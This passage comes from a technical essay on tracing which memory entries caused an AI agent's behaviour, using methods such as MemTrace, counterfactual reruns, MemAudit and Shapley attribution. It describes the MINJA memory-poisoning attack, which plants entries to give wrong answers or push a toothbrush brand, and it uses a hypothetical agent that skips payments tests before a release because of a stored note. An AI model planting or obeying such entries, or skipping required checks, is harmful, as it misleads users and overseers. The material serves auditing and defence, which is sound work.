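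The equation preserves memory quality only if the weights the model reports are close to the probabilities with which it would otherwise have chosen. Models may report these weights inaccurately, so the tests matter more here than the proof. Across six combinations of model and memory system, the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answers, went from 0.2816 to 0.2804 on LoCoMo. The score rose with A-MEM but fell with Graphiti, from 0.2490 to 0.2353.

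MemMark also computes a cryptographic fingerprint of each decision, covering the context, the candidates, their weights and the final choice. It combines a session's fingerprints into a single value and signs this value together with the identities of the agent, the user and the session. It stores the data for checking a decision in the memory record itself, so a surviving payments note could point back to session 12 even if every transcript had disappeared. The check also requires the list of candidates, so the same data might reveal which other wordings the model had generated.

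In the tests, a checker with only the final store recovered all 40 bits of the signature, while one with the wrong key recovered 15% of them. With partial logs, the share of bits recovered was roughly proportional to the share of the log that survived: 8% with a tenth of the log, 51% with half and 90% with nine tenths. Changing the content of entries in A-MEM lowered average recovery to about 90% at the mildest setting and 47% at the strongest. Deleting records didn't affect the signature in those that remained, and the checker reported the missing ones.

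MemMark can't help with a store that existed before anyone installed it. The check on a bare store also depends on the extra data inside each record, so stripping out that data would presumably remove the evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested two memory systems on one benchmark and left migration and periodic summarising to future work. Even a perfect match would only tie the payments note to a particular agent's memory system. It wouldn't show why the model wrote the note or whether the agent acted on it in session 57.

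### Searching the record for a faulty step

Complete logs are too long to read from start to finish. The logs Deng and colleagues collected contained more than a million tokens per system, and close to ten million for the more advanced systems. Their method, MemTrace, organises the log as a graph and gives a model tools for searching it.

Developers first add logging statements to the memory system's source code. The resulting graph has two kinds of node: variables (data such as messages, entries and prompts) and operations (steps such as a model call or a retrieval). An arrow runs from each variable to the operations that use it, and from each operation to the variables it produces. When an operation changes an entry, the graph adds the new version and keeps the old one. Deleting an entry links it to a deletion marker. The average graph had about 2,260 nodes and 3,610 arrows.

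In the payments example, the graph would run from the issue comment through an extraction step to the note, then through a retrieval step in session 57 to the context, the model's response and the test command. The program records these links while it runs, so nobody has to guess them from the text afterwards. But the graph will be missing any step the developers didn't log.

MemTrace searches for the "earliest decisive faulty operation". To qualify, an operation $o$ must be faulty, every operation upstream of it must be correct, and correcting its output must turn the failure into a success. Let $Z(\mathcal{G})$ be 1 if the system fails in graph $\mathcal{G}$ and 0 if it succeeds. Let $\mathcal{G}^{(o,*)}$ be the same graph with the output of $o$ corrected and with every later step that depends on it working ideally. Correcting $o$ rescues the outcome if:

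$$Z(\mathcal{G}^{(o,*)}) = 0$$

If $\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{G})$ is the set of operations that meet all three conditions, and $t_o$ is the time at which operation $o$ ran, the target is the earliest of them:

$$o^* = \underset{o \in \mathcal{D}(\mathcal{G})}{\arg\min}\ t_o$$

Suppose the issue comment only complained about the payments tests, and the model in session 12 added the advice to skip them. The extraction is then the first faulty operation. If the note were corrected, an ideal agent in session 57 would run the tests, so the extraction is the earliest decisive faulty operation.

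This differs from the note's influence. If the real agent in session 57 would have skipped the tests anyway because they were slow, the note's influence compared with deletion would be zero. The definition would still select the extraction in session 12, because it replaces the real agent with an ideal one.

The definition can also miss an influential note that contains no error. If the comment did advise skipping the tests, and this was good advice at the time, the extraction was correct. MemTrace would then look for a later fault, perhaps in the response that followed the advice after it was outdated. A developer tracing the source of the behaviour would still want to find the note.

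### The search, step by step

MemTrace starts from only a few messages, because starting from every message in the history would give it far too many paths to follow. To choose them, it joins the question to the correct answer and uses the combined text to search the original messages, once by comparing embeddings and once by comparing words. It then combines the two rankings and puts the top eight messages, along with the question, on a list of variables to explore. The list holds up to 16, which leaves room for variables it discovers as it explores.

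The model then works forwards in time, starting with the earliest variable on the list. It reads the operations that used or produced that variable. If it judges one of them to be the decisive fault, the search ends. Otherwise it removes the variable from the list, adds the relevant variables downstream of it, and moves on to the earliest one left.

For the payments bug, the list might begin with the issue comment from session 12 and the release request from session 57. The model would first compare the comment with the note extracted from it. If the note was faithful, the model would add it to the list and then examine the cleanup job, the retrieval and the response. The search stops after 200 rounds if it hasn't found a fault. To save space, the model can preview an operation without its data, and it can page or search through long texts.

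A variant called MemTrace-OBS drops the arrows. It records each operation as a block of text with its inputs, outputs and comments, sorts the blocks by time, and lets the model search them by text pattern, much as a coding agent searches a large codebase. The model could search for "payments" and go straight to session 57 without following the note through the sessions in between.

### How often the search succeeds

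To test both variants, Deng and colleagues built MemTraceBench, a set of 160 human-labelled failures, 40 from each of four memory systems answering questions about long conversations. One system keeps the conversation in a long context. Another uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), storing the raw text and retrieving passages from it. The other two are Mem0 and EverMemOS, which uses a model to judge whether the retrieved results are sufficient.

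Each label names the faulty operation and the type of error. The information may never have entered memory, or an update may have damaged it. A deletion may have removed it, although no failure in the set involved a deletion. Otherwise, retrieval may have missed it, or the model may have had it in context and still answered wrongly.

The table gives GPT-5.4's results. In the "all at once" baseline, the model receives the last 600,000 tokens of the log in its context and has to find the fault.

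| | All at once | MemTrace | MemTrace-OBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct error type, all systems | 51.9% | 54.4% | 53.8% |
| Correct operation, all systems | 18.8% | 38.1% | 46.3% |
| Correct operation, long context | 0% | 20.0% | 7.5% |
| Correct operation, RAG | 52.5% | 65.8% | 87.5% |
| Correct operation, Mem0 | 5.0% | 59.2% | 55.0% |
| Correct operation, EverMemOS | 17.5% | 7.5% | 35.0% |
| Tokens per failure | 1.17 million | 1.88 million | 0.30 million |
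| Minutes per failure | 0.9 | 4.1 | 1.0 |

Text search has the better overall score and uses about a sixth as many tokens as graph search, but much of its lead comes from RAG. RAG stores messages unchanged, so its faults occur in retrieval or in the response, near the end of the log. Deng and colleagues found that a model with text search tends to go straight to these late steps. The payments case is probably closer to Mem0, where faults more often occur in extraction or updating. On Mem0, graph search did better by fewer than two cases in 40. I'd treat the two as about equal for tracing a bad note, and try text search first because it uses fewer tokens.

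Both scores are too low to act on without checking. Across all systems, even the better variant picked the wrong operation more often than the right one. The gain over the baseline in naming the error type was also small, at two or three percentage points. Accuracy depended heavily on the model, so a stronger one may well do better. With GPT-4.1 mini, MemTrace found the right operation in 14% of cases and the text variant in 9%.

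The labels are uncertain too. Three annotators from the author team labelled each case, and on their first pass, disagreement between pairs of annotators ranged from 3% to 46%. They settled the labels by majority vote or discussion. The annotation page also included guesses from a preliminary attribution program, which may have drawn some annotators towards the same answer. The annotators set aside 67 apparent failures because the benchmark's own answer or evidence was faulty.

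Verdicts that are right only part of the time can still help a developer who has hundreds of failures. In another experiment, Deng and colleagues used MemTrace to decide which of Mem0's prompts to rewrite. After three rounds, Mem0's score on LoCoMo conversations held out from the rewriting rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. Without these verdicts, the same optimiser rewrote all three prompts each time, and the score fell to 44.7%. A developer tracing a single payments bug has no other verdicts to offset a wrong one.

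### What the search takes for granted

MemTrace needs the correct answer, both to choose its starting messages and to judge each step. Developers seldom have one when a product fails in use. With the correct answer in the query, the top eight messages included 70% of the relevant ones. This fell to 60% with the question alone and 62% with the question plus the system's wrong answer. These figures cover only the choice of starting messages, so they don't show how much the final accuracy would drop. For the payments bug, the developer knows what should have happened, and "run the payments tests" could serve as the answer. If nobody agrees on the right behaviour, MemTrace has no correct answer to judge each step against.

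A lineage record can give a search better starting points. When Deng and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the messages that held the evidence, the graph search found the right operation in 54% of cases instead of 44%, excluding the long-context system. Adding a short description of how the memory system works raised this to 58%. Similarly, a team that had logged the source of entry 41 could start from the issue comment.

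The result also depends on how finely developers divide the work into operations. In EverMemOS, a search may miss an entry, and a model may then wrongly judge the results sufficient. Deng and colleagues couldn't reliably tell which step had failed, so they logged the whole retrieval as one operation. If a payments team logged "update memory" as one step, it would learn that the update went wrong, but not whether the extraction or the merge caused the error.

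MemTrace assumes that one decisive fault exists. If two independent notes both advised skipping the payments tests, correcting only one might change nothing, so neither would count as decisive. Deng and colleagues define a smallest set of faults that would fix the outcome if corrected together, but they leave finding such sets to future work.

The model's verdict that correcting an operation would have fixed the outcome is also untested, because nobody reruns the system with the correction. Testing a repair to an early entry could mean replaying hundreds of later interactions, and Deng and colleagues add that a later step may fail for other reasons even after the repair.

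## Rerunning the later session without the entry

Searching the logs can point to the payments note, but finding out whether the note made a difference takes an experiment. The most direct one is a counterfactual run, which restarts session 57 from its original starting state without the note. The model's output is partly random, so a single run proves little. The investigator needs two groups of runs, called arms, one with the note and one without.

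### Setting up the two arms

Both arms start from a copy of what the agent had when session 57 began: the memory store, the project files, the standing instructions, the developer's request, the model version and the sampling settings. The current memory store is unsuitable because the agent may have added notes to it during session 57, such as "released without payments tests, as usual".

If the agent opened the note partway through the session, the runs can start just before that point, with the earlier messages and tool results held fixed. This takes less compute and removes some of the variation between runs. Starting any later could hide the note's effect. If the agent has already written "leaving out payments, known flaky" in its plan, that line stays in the context of the runs with and without the note, and the agent will probably skip the tests in both.

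The investigator then decides what, if anything, replaces the note in the second arm. Leaving a gap tests the effect of deleting the note. A third arm, with an unrelated note of the same length, can show whether any text in that place would have had the same effect.

The arm with the note needs fresh runs too. The original session is a biased comparison because the investigator chose it for its skipped tests. Suppose the agent skips the tests in 70% of runs with the note. It will then run them in 30% of reruns even when nothing has changed. If the note is irrelevant, an investigator who removes it and reruns the session once therefore has a 30% chance of wrongly blaming it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool for tracing agent failures to individual steps, and bases its whole method on reruns that change nothing except the random draw.

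It also helps to alternate runs between the two arms, so that if the company hosting the model changes something on the second day, the change affects both arms about equally.

Before looking at any runs, the investigator should write down a scoring rule. For example, a run counts as a skip if the agent issues the release command without first running the payments tests. The rule should also cover runs that crash and runs where the agent stops to ask the developer a question. A program can apply such a rule to the command log. Shah prefers this to using a model as a judge, because the judge adds its own noise.

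### Fourteen skips against three

Suppose the agent skips the payments tests in 14 of 20 runs with the note and in 3 of 20 without it. The note's influence, compared with deletion, is the difference between the two rates:

$$\hat{p}_1 - \hat{p}_0 = \frac{14}{20} - \frac{3}{20} = 0.55$$

The standard error estimates how much this difference would vary if someone repeated the whole experiment:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{20} + \frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{20}} \approx 0.13$$

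An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 0.30 to 0.80. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a difference this large, but 20 runs per arm are too few to distinguish a note that adds 35 percentage points from one that adds 75.

The formula is a little optimistic with so few runs. A method based on Wilson intervals, which are more accurate in small samples, gives 0.25 to 0.73. More runs narrow the interval slowly. At these rates, narrowing it to 10 percentage points either way takes about 130 runs per arm. Even if the agent had never skipped the tests in the 20 runs without the note, its true skip rate could still be as high as about 14%.

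Testing many entries produces false alarms. An investigator who tests 40 entries that have no effect this way should expect about two to look influential by chance. A second batch of runs for the entries that stand out will usually show which results were false alarms.

### From the rates to the run that happened

The developer wants to know whether the note made the difference in one release. Like the earlier rates of 80% and 30%, the rates of 70% and 15% only put bounds on the probability that it did. If they were exact, that probability would be between 79% (55 of every 70 skips) and 100%.

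Sampling noise makes the lower bound much less certain, because the bound depends on the ratio of the two rates and three skips in 20 runs give only a rough estimate of the smaller rate. An approximate 95% interval for the bound reaches down to 37%. The developer can be confident that the note makes skipping more common, but less confident that the skip that day would not have happened without it.

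Even with the note deleted, a 15% skip rate would mean that about one release in seven still goes out without the payments tests.

### When the old conditions are gone

Even identical inputs may not reproduce a session. Setting the temperature to 0 makes the program pick the most probable token every time, but Shah points out that hosted models still vary because servers process requests in batches of different sizes, which changes the rounding errors. Some frontier models also don't accept a temperature setting. Shah's tool therefore reports how often a replay reproduces the original actions. The replay was exact with a model on a local machine that handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed.

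Tools are harder to restore. A program can feed recorded tool results back to the agent only while the agent makes the same calls. The agent in session 57 never ran the payments tests, so if an agent in the second arm runs them, there is no recorded result to return. The investigator therefore needs a working copy of the project as it stood that day, plus a harmless stand-in for the release command so that none of the 40 reruns ships a real release. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools with reproducible outputs and include none with real side effects.

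Websites change as well. If the issue tracker now marks the payments tests as fixed, an agent that checks it may run them for that reason. If nobody can recover the old page, the agent at least sees the same new page in both arms. The comparison is still fair, but it measures the note's influence under today's conditions.

Removing one entry can also bring in another. In the invented log of session 57, retrieval returned entries 41, 12 and 77, and the program dropped 77 to save space. With entry 41 gone, 77 would fit. If entry 77 contains a complaint that the payments tests take 40 minutes, the agent may skip them anyway, and entry 41 will seem less influential than it was. Rerunning retrieval shows what deleting the entry would do in practice, while keeping the rest of the context exactly as logged isolates the effect of the entry's text. Pan and colleagues repeat each pair of runs three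 times, because retrieval and the order of entries can vary from run to run.

The provider may have retired the model. Shah's tool can swap in a different model from any step onwards, but the result then describes the new model. A successor may react differently to the same text. Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, gave the same kind of wrong advice to two models from one family. The task success rate fell by 9.1 percentage points for the smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, and by 20.8 for the larger, Qwen3.5-27B. Teams that use open-weight models can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the weights.

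### Wrong advice on many tasks

Chen and colleagues studied agents that complete tasks in a web browser. They ran each of many tasks once with a memory and once without, rather than repeating one task many times. The agent always picked the most probable token, and both runs started from the same state of the website, so little besides the memory could make the runs differ. Averaging over tasks shows how much such memories matter in general. This design can't give the rate at which an agent would repeat one particular behaviour, which the 40 payments runs estimate.

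The memories were short passages of dos and don'ts. For reviewing a product, the helpful memory contained instructions to open the product's page and click "Write a Review". The conflicting memory contained instructions to go to a "My Reviews" section in the account dashboard, and a warning that the product page was unreliable. Helpful and conflicting memories had almost the same average length.

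The study divides a memory's effect into three stages. Entry means that the memory changes the first action it could affect. Propagation means that the change persists in later steps, and recovery means that the agent returns to a correct path. In session 57, entry might be a plan that omits the payments tests, and propagation might be a test command that follows that plan. Recovery would mean that the agent noticed the omission before the release.

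To test these stages, Chen and colleagues varied when the agent could see the memory. The early schedule showed it only at the first step, the persistent schedule at every step, and the late schedule only from the third step onward. They first used 77 tasks from WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites for testing agents. Persistent exposure to conflicting memory lowered the success rates of all five models, and for Qwen3.5-27B the drop was about 2.4 times as large as with early exposure. Late exposure had little effect, perhaps because a typical run lasted only seven steps.

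A judge model then identified the runs where the agent's first action followed the conflicting advice. The table compares success on those tasks with and without the memory, under persistent exposure.

| Model | Followed the advice | Success without memory | Success with conflicting memory | Loss in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63% | 23.4% | 21.3% | 2.1 (−10.6 to 14.9) |
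| Gemma-4-26B | 63% | 38.1% | 30.9% | 7.1 (−4.8 to 19.1) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 26.4% | 17.0% | 9.4 (−3.8 to 22.6) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72% | 46.3% | 27.8% | 18.5 (3.7 to 33.3) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 66% | 49.0% | 23.5% | 25.5 (11.8 to 39.2) |

Chen and colleagues call this pattern the compliance trap. The models follow bad advice about equally often, but the stronger models' success rates fall more as a result. The larger fall is partly arithmetic, since a model that succeeds on 23% of tasks can't lose more than 23 percentage points. The intervals for three of the five models also include zero.

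The two Qwen models returned to their usual path in about 13% of cases after conflicting memory led them off it, compared with roughly 31% for the two Gemma models. Returning to the path didn't guarantee success, because some early mistakes were irreversible.

The 77 tasks probably exaggerate the effects, because Chen and colleagues selected tasks where memory changed the outcome for at least one of the Qwen models. They therefore built a second set, MemTrapBench, with 231 longer tasks that they didn't select by the size of memory's effect. Persistent conflicting memory lowered success there by 9.5 to 26.0 points across four models, and helpful memory raised it by 25.5 to 30.7. Advice meant for a different task changed success by less than three points either way, so extra text alone doesn't explain the drop from conflicting memory.

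Results on three open-weight models were almost the same whether the conflicting memory appeared in the standing instructions or at the end of each web page. If coding agents behave similarly, a note that loads at the start may be about as risky as one the agent opens later through a tool. But the experiments covered only web browsing, and the researchers designed the advice to be wrong, so the results don't show how often agents follow bad notes they wrote themselves.

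### Finding the harmful entry after an attack

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, apply reruns to a store that an attacker has poisoned. After a harmful event, their method removes one retrieved entry at a time and replays the event. The score of entry $m_i$ is the resulting drop in harm:

$$\mathrm{CMIS}(m_i) = h(q^*, y^*) - h\big(q^*,\ f(q^*, R(q^*, M \setminus \{m_i\}))\big)$$

Here $q^*$ is the request, $y^*$ the harmful output and $M$ the memory store. $R$ retrieves entries, $f$ is the agent, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. For each harmful event, the method needs one replay per retrieved entry, so an agent that retrieves five entries needs five replays.

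The first term is always 1 because the method starts from harmful events. An entry can therefore get a full score if the replay turns out well by chance. Adding up scores over many events reduces this problem, but a team with a single payments bug would need to repeat each replay and include reruns with the store unchanged.

MemAudit combines the replay score with a second score for how much an entry contradicts similar entries in the store. Tan and colleagues tested the combination on MINJA, an attack that plants entries through ordinary conversation. In one setting, the entries made the agent give wrong answers to questions containing the word "food". In the other, they steered people shopping for toothbrushes to a particular brand. With GPT-4o, removing the entries that MemAudit ranked highest cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 0% in the first setting and from 83.3% to 0% in the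 second. Removing the same number of entries at random left the success rate at 74% and 87.3%.

Replay alone worked much less well, leaving attack success rates of 32% and 48.3%. The combined result also depends heavily on the weight given to the replay score. At a weight of 0.6, no attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in the first setting, but at 0.4 and 0.8 the attack success rates were 34% and 29%. Tan and colleagues compared these weights on the same tasks they used for the main result, so some of the method's success may reflect a lucky choice of weight. For DeepSeek, another model, they report both 10% and 0% for what appears to be the same test.

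The method also fails abruptly when poisoned entries are common. In the first setting, it worked with 20% of the store poisoned, but at 25% the attack on GPT-4o still succeeded 60% of the time. Removing one entry has little effect when others support the same behaviour. The validation measures attack success after the clean-up, so it doesn't show how many of the removed entries were harmless.

### Finding the step where the agent committed itself

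Removing an entry can show that it matters, but not when the agent acted on it. Shah's tool can intervene at any step of a session by resampling the agent's action, forcing a different one, editing a tool result or the context, or changing the model. It then reruns the rest of the session many times from that point. To remove the payments note, it would edit the context, or the tool result if the agent had opened the note with a file tool.

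Redrawing a step also redraws everything after it, which makes early steps look more important than they are. Suppose the agent in session 57 lists the project's files, makes a plan, runs some tests and releases. Redrawing the file listing would sometimes prevent the bug, but only because the agent then makes a new plan. Shah picks the latest step where redrawing still has an effect whose interval excludes zero, and calls it the point of commitment. If redrawing the plan often prevents the bug and redrawing the test command doesn't, the plan is the point of commitment. With too few runs, a real effect at a later step can go undetected, so the chosen step is too early.

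The method requires a batch of continuations for every step. Running twenty for each of ten steps makes 200 partial sessions, though those that start from later steps are short. Shah validated the method on small artificial processes with known causes. In a three-step process, it correctly picked the middle step. A second estimator shares the credit between steps that cause a failure only in combination. These tests show that the calculations work as intended, but they don't measure how accurate the tool is on real agents with memory.

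### Comparing answers before storing a memory

ConMem, the system with the vegetarian dinner example, compares answers with and without a memory before the memory has done any harm. For the payments note, the three requests it invents might be to prepare a release, to correct a typo in the documentation, and to prepare a release after someone has fixed the tests.

For each request, one model call judges which of the two answers is better without being told which one used the memory. Another checks whether the memory changed the answer. ConMem adds points for useful changes and subtracts them for unnecessary or risky ones, then stores the memory if the total is positive. A further call decides ties. The process takes about 14 model calls per memory, with response times totalling nearly six minutes on average.

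Zhang and colleagues compared ConMem's decisions with those of users on 1,079 candidate memories and found that they agreed in 75.2% of cases. Since users wanted to keep 72.2% of the memories, a program that stored everything would have agreed with them almost as often. ConMem rejected only 39% of the memories that users didn't want.

The most useful result for tracing is that agreement fell to 55.1% in a test that left out the check on whether the memory had changed the answer. ConMem generates only one answer per arm, and two answers can differ in quality for reasons unrelated to the memory. The check reduces this problem, but it relies on a model's reading of the two answers. Repeated runs would measure the random variation directly.

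### Removing a sentence without rerunning the session

A method that takes less compute keeps the recorded action and measures how probable it would have been without a given sentence. The model processes the existing text and returns the probability of each token in the action. It generates nothing new, so no tools have to run.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, do this in two stages. They first reveal the session's history to the model one piece at a time and note where the probability of the final action jumps. Then they score each sentence $s$ in the pieces that caused the largest jumps. With $a$ for the action and $C$ for the history up to and including that piece, the scores are:

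$$\mathrm{Drop}(s) = \log p(a \mid C) - \log p(a \mid C \setminus s)$$

$$\mathrm{Hold}(s) = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid C)$$

The first score is high if removing the sentence makes the action less likely. The second is high if the sentence alone makes the action likely. The method adds the two and ranks the sentences by the total.

In one test, an agent instructed to discourage expensive purchases recommended a $1,000 chair. The top-ranked sentence came from a user's earlier report that an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800. The agent seems to have generalised from one lucky purchase.

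Qian and colleagues tested eight sessions with Llama-3.1-70B, some driven by memory and others by tool results. Five people marked the sentences they thought had most likely led to the action, and a sentence counted as correct only if all five had marked it. The top-ranked sentence was correct 94% of the time, compared with 81% for a method that only removes sentences. This shows agreement with human judgement on a small set of cases. Checking the rankings against reruns would be more convincing, because people might overlook an influence.

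The scores also apply only to the exact wording of one action. Suppose the recorded test command has a probability of 0.40 with the payments note and 0.05 without it. The drop is $\ln 8$, or about 2.1, but the agent could skip the tests with many other commands, and their probabilities might rise when this one falls. The method also requires access to the probability the model assigns to a given text, which hosted services often don't provide. Where it is available, the method could narrow 300 notes to a handful worth testing with reruns.

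### Asking the agent why it acted

The quickest option is to ask the agent why it skipped the tests, which takes one model call and may suggest a cause nobody had considered. The question closest to a rerun is "What would have had to be different for you to run the tests?"

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models answer this kind of question poorly. When they described a change that would alter their decision, they tended to choose one so large that it was bound to work. For example, the payments agent might answer that it would have run the tests if the developer had insisted on every test. That is probably true, but it doesn't show whether the note mattered. When the models chose smaller changes, those were less likely to alter the decision. Telling the models to predict their own behaviour first didn't significantly improve the answers.

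Newer evidence is somewhat more favourable. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are more often right when they name a change that would alter their decision. However, one style of prompt made the explanations look more like human reasoning but less faithful. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped both people and model judges predict a model's answers to altered questions, although the benefit depended on how the researchers altered the questions.

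Text in the context can also shape what an agent reports about itself. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), four frontier models worked on an impossible task and rated how unpleasant it was. Their ratings fell by 1.17 points on a seven-point scale after they used a tool described as providing relief, even though none of the 200 runs succeeded. The models were reporting internal states, not reasons for actions, but an agent that reads "flaky" and "skip" in the payments note might still cite those words whether or not they influenced its choice.

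A different model could read the transcript, but on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark that Shah cites, the best model judge identified the faulty step only about 14% of the time. Current models may do better, but they would still be inferring the cause from the transcript.

An agent's explanation is more useful as a prediction to test. Before starting the reruns, the investigator can ask the agent whether it would have skipped the tests without the note. If it says it would not have, but skips them equally often with and without the note, the investigator should trust the reruns over the explanation.

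## When several entries act together

Suppose a background job writes a project summary every night, and the summary in the context of session 57 repeats the note's advice to skip the payments tests. The agent skips the tests in 70% of runs when its context contains the note, the summary or both, and in 15% of runs when it contains neither. An investigator who removes only the note will find that the skip rate stays at 70% and may conclude that the note is harmless. Removing only the summary gives the same result. Removing both lowers the rate by 55 percentage points.

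*Beyond Marginal Influence* (Subrahmanyam and Choudhary, 2026) proves that any group of two or more entries can together affect a decision even though removing any one of them changes nothing. This happens when each entry alone is enough to produce the decision, so the decision changes only if all of them are removed. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary also built 6,912 artificial memory problems with known answers. A program that kept only the entries whose individual removal changed the decision kept enough to reach the right decision in just two thirds of the problems.

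### Overlapping, joint and cancelling entries

Some entries matter only in combination. One note might record that the payments tests are flaky, and another might contain advice to skip flaky tests before a release. Neither note by itself gives the agent much reason to skip the payments tests. In this example, removing either note lowers the skip rate by 0.55, and removing both also lowers it by 0.55. An investigator who adds the two separate results gets 1.10, which is twice the effect of removing both.

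One entry can also cancel another's effect. If a later note records that the payments tests have been stable since March, the agent may ignore the older warning and skip the tests only as often as it would with no memory. Deleting the warning then changes nothing, but the warning would affect the agent again if someone deleted the later note.

The table gives invented skip rates for each pattern.

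| | Note and copied summary | Two notes that matter only jointly | Note and later correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither in context | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| First only | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Second only | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Drop after removing the first | 0 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Drop after removing the second | 0 | 0.55 | −0.55 |
| Drop after removing both | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |

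Removing both entries reveals the copied advice but misses the cancelling pair. An investigator needs all four rates to tell the patterns apart.

### Dividing the effect with Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among its players. Here the players are the $n$ memory entries, and $v(S)$ is the skip rate when the context contains only the entries in the set $S$. Imagine adding the entries to an empty context one at a time, in every possible order. An entry's Shapley value is the average change in the skip rate when it joins:

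$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(P_i(\pi)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(P_i(\pi)\big)\Big]$$

The sum covers all $n!$ orders $\pi$, and $P_i(\pi)$ is the set of entries that come before entry $i$ in that order.

The note and the summary have only two orders. If the note comes first, it raises the rate from 0.15 to 0.70. If it comes second, the summary has already raised the rate and the note adds nothing:

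$$\phi_{\text{note}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.70 - 0.15) + (0.70 - 0.70)\big] = 0.275$$

The summary also gets 0.275, and the two values add up to the full effect of 0.55. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) lists four conditions that only the Shapley value meets in full. The values add up to the total effect, an entry that never changes anything gets zero, and interchangeable entries get equal shares. The fourth condition, linearity, means that if an investigator scores runs by a weighted sum of two outcomes, each entry's Shapley value is the same weighted sum of its values for those outcomes.

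The two notes that matter only jointly also have Shapley values of 0.275 each, but they need a different repair. Deleting either one removes the extra skips, while deleting one copy of duplicated advice removes none. The interaction, which Xiao and colleagues calculated for their two routes, distinguishes these cases. It is the effect of both entries together minus the sum of their separate effects. Here it is −0.55 for the note and its copy and +0.55 for the joint pair. With 20 runs for each of the four rates, the approximate 95% interval would be 0.08 to 0.47 for the note's Shapley value and −0.93 to −0.17 for its interaction with the copy. These 80 runs would therefore be enough to show that the two texts overlap, but would give only a rough estimate of how much.

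As more entries repeat the same advice, the Shapley value of each one falls. If ten entries said to skip the payments tests, each would have a value of 0.055. A team that ranked entries by Shapley value could therefore overlook the most widely copied advice in the store. Halpern (2014) makes a similar point about voting in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, where each person who voted for the winner is less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one.

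### Why an equal split doesn't show which entry came first

The calculation uses only the skip rates, which would be the same whether the job had copied the note into the summary, the agent had copied the summary into the note, or both had come from the issue comment. The equal split follows from the rule about interchangeable entries and doesn't show where either entry came from.

Frye and colleagues relax that rule. Their asymmetric Shapley values can average over only the orders in which known ancestors come before their descendants. The note then gets the full 0.55 and the summary gets zero. That split matches the effect of never having written the note, provided the summary had no other source for the advice. Putting descendants first gives the summary 0.55 and the note zero, which matches the effect of deleting the note just before session 57.

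The choice can matter in real data. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. Sex had a relatively small ordinary Shapley value, but it had the largest value of any input once they put sex, age, race and native country ahead of inputs these can affect, such as occupation and working hours.

Someone still has to supply the ancestry, usually from a lineage record, and a wrong link can shift all the credit to one entry. In an example from *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), two inputs each had a value of about −1/4. Adding a causal link of zero strength between them changed the asymmetric values to 0 and −1/2. If a log wrongly listed the summary as a copy of the payments note, the same calculation would give the note all the credit, even though it never influenced the summary.

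### Sampling combinations with MeClear

A set of $n$ entries has $2^n$ subsets. Testing all 32 subsets of five entries 20 times each would take 640 sessions, and 20 entries have more than a million subsets. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) therefore treats exact Shapley values as feasible only for small numbers of retrieved documents. It also notes that documents retrieved for the same query tend to overlap, so redundancy is probably common in agent memory too.

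*MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) samples the combinations instead. It starts with a fixed set of retrieved entries and removes each one separately. It treats a result near zero as inconclusive, since another entry may be masking the effect. It then draws 16 random orders, adds the entries one at a time in each order, and averages how much each entry changes the agent's rate of correct answers. Harmful entries get negative values. The method doesn't group entries beforehand, and it reuses earlier results when a subset recurs.

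To check the estimates, MeClear ranks the entries with values below −0.05 from most to least harmful. It removes the first, then the first two, and so on, testing the agent each time. It selects the removal with the largest gain, provided the answer is then correct, and breaks ties in favour of removing fewer entries. If no removal works, the context stays as it was. MeClear hides the selected entries only for that question and leaves the store unchanged.

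Yang and colleagues tested it on 745 cases built from ten LoCoMo conversations, with Kimi-k2.6 as the agent and Qwen3.6-Flash as the judge. They inserted false entries and kept only the cases whose structure they could confirm by running the agent. In 375 cases, one false entry was enough to cause a wrong answer. In 285, either of two entries was enough, and in 85 the answer was wrong only when both were present.

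Removing entries one at a time restored the correct answer in 87.2% of the cases with one false entry, but in only 6.3% of the redundant cases. MeClear restored it in 89.6% and 68.4% of these cases, respectively, and in 91.8% of the joint cases. The overall totals imply a rate of roughly 90% for single removal in the joint cases, as expected, because removing either entry in a joint pair is enough. Across all cases, MeClear restored the correct answer in 82.3% and single removal in 56.8%, with nearly all of the difference coming from the redundant cases.

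Other methods that test combinations did about as well. ContextCite, an earlier method that also removes several parts of the context at once, restored 81.5%, which was within the margin of error of MeClear's result. A third such method, ProxySPEX, restored 77.3% but picked out exactly the false entries in 54.2% of cases, compared with 47.0% for MeClear. MeClear selected an average of 0.62 harmless entries per case.

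The estimates for single entries are rough. Yang and colleagues give a formula for how far sampling can move them from the exact values. With five entries and 16 orders, the formula puts every estimate within about 0.81 of its exact value at 95% confidence, on a scale from −1 to 1. This is a worst-case bound, and the test results suggest that typical errors are much smaller. But in one case, two paraphrases of the same false date got −0.094 and −0.219, although each alone had lowered the agent's score by the same amount. MeClear still removed both and restored the right answer. The fixed threshold of −0.05 could also miss a weak effect spread over many copies. If five copies together lowered accuracy by 0.20, each would get about −0.04, and the method would miss them all.

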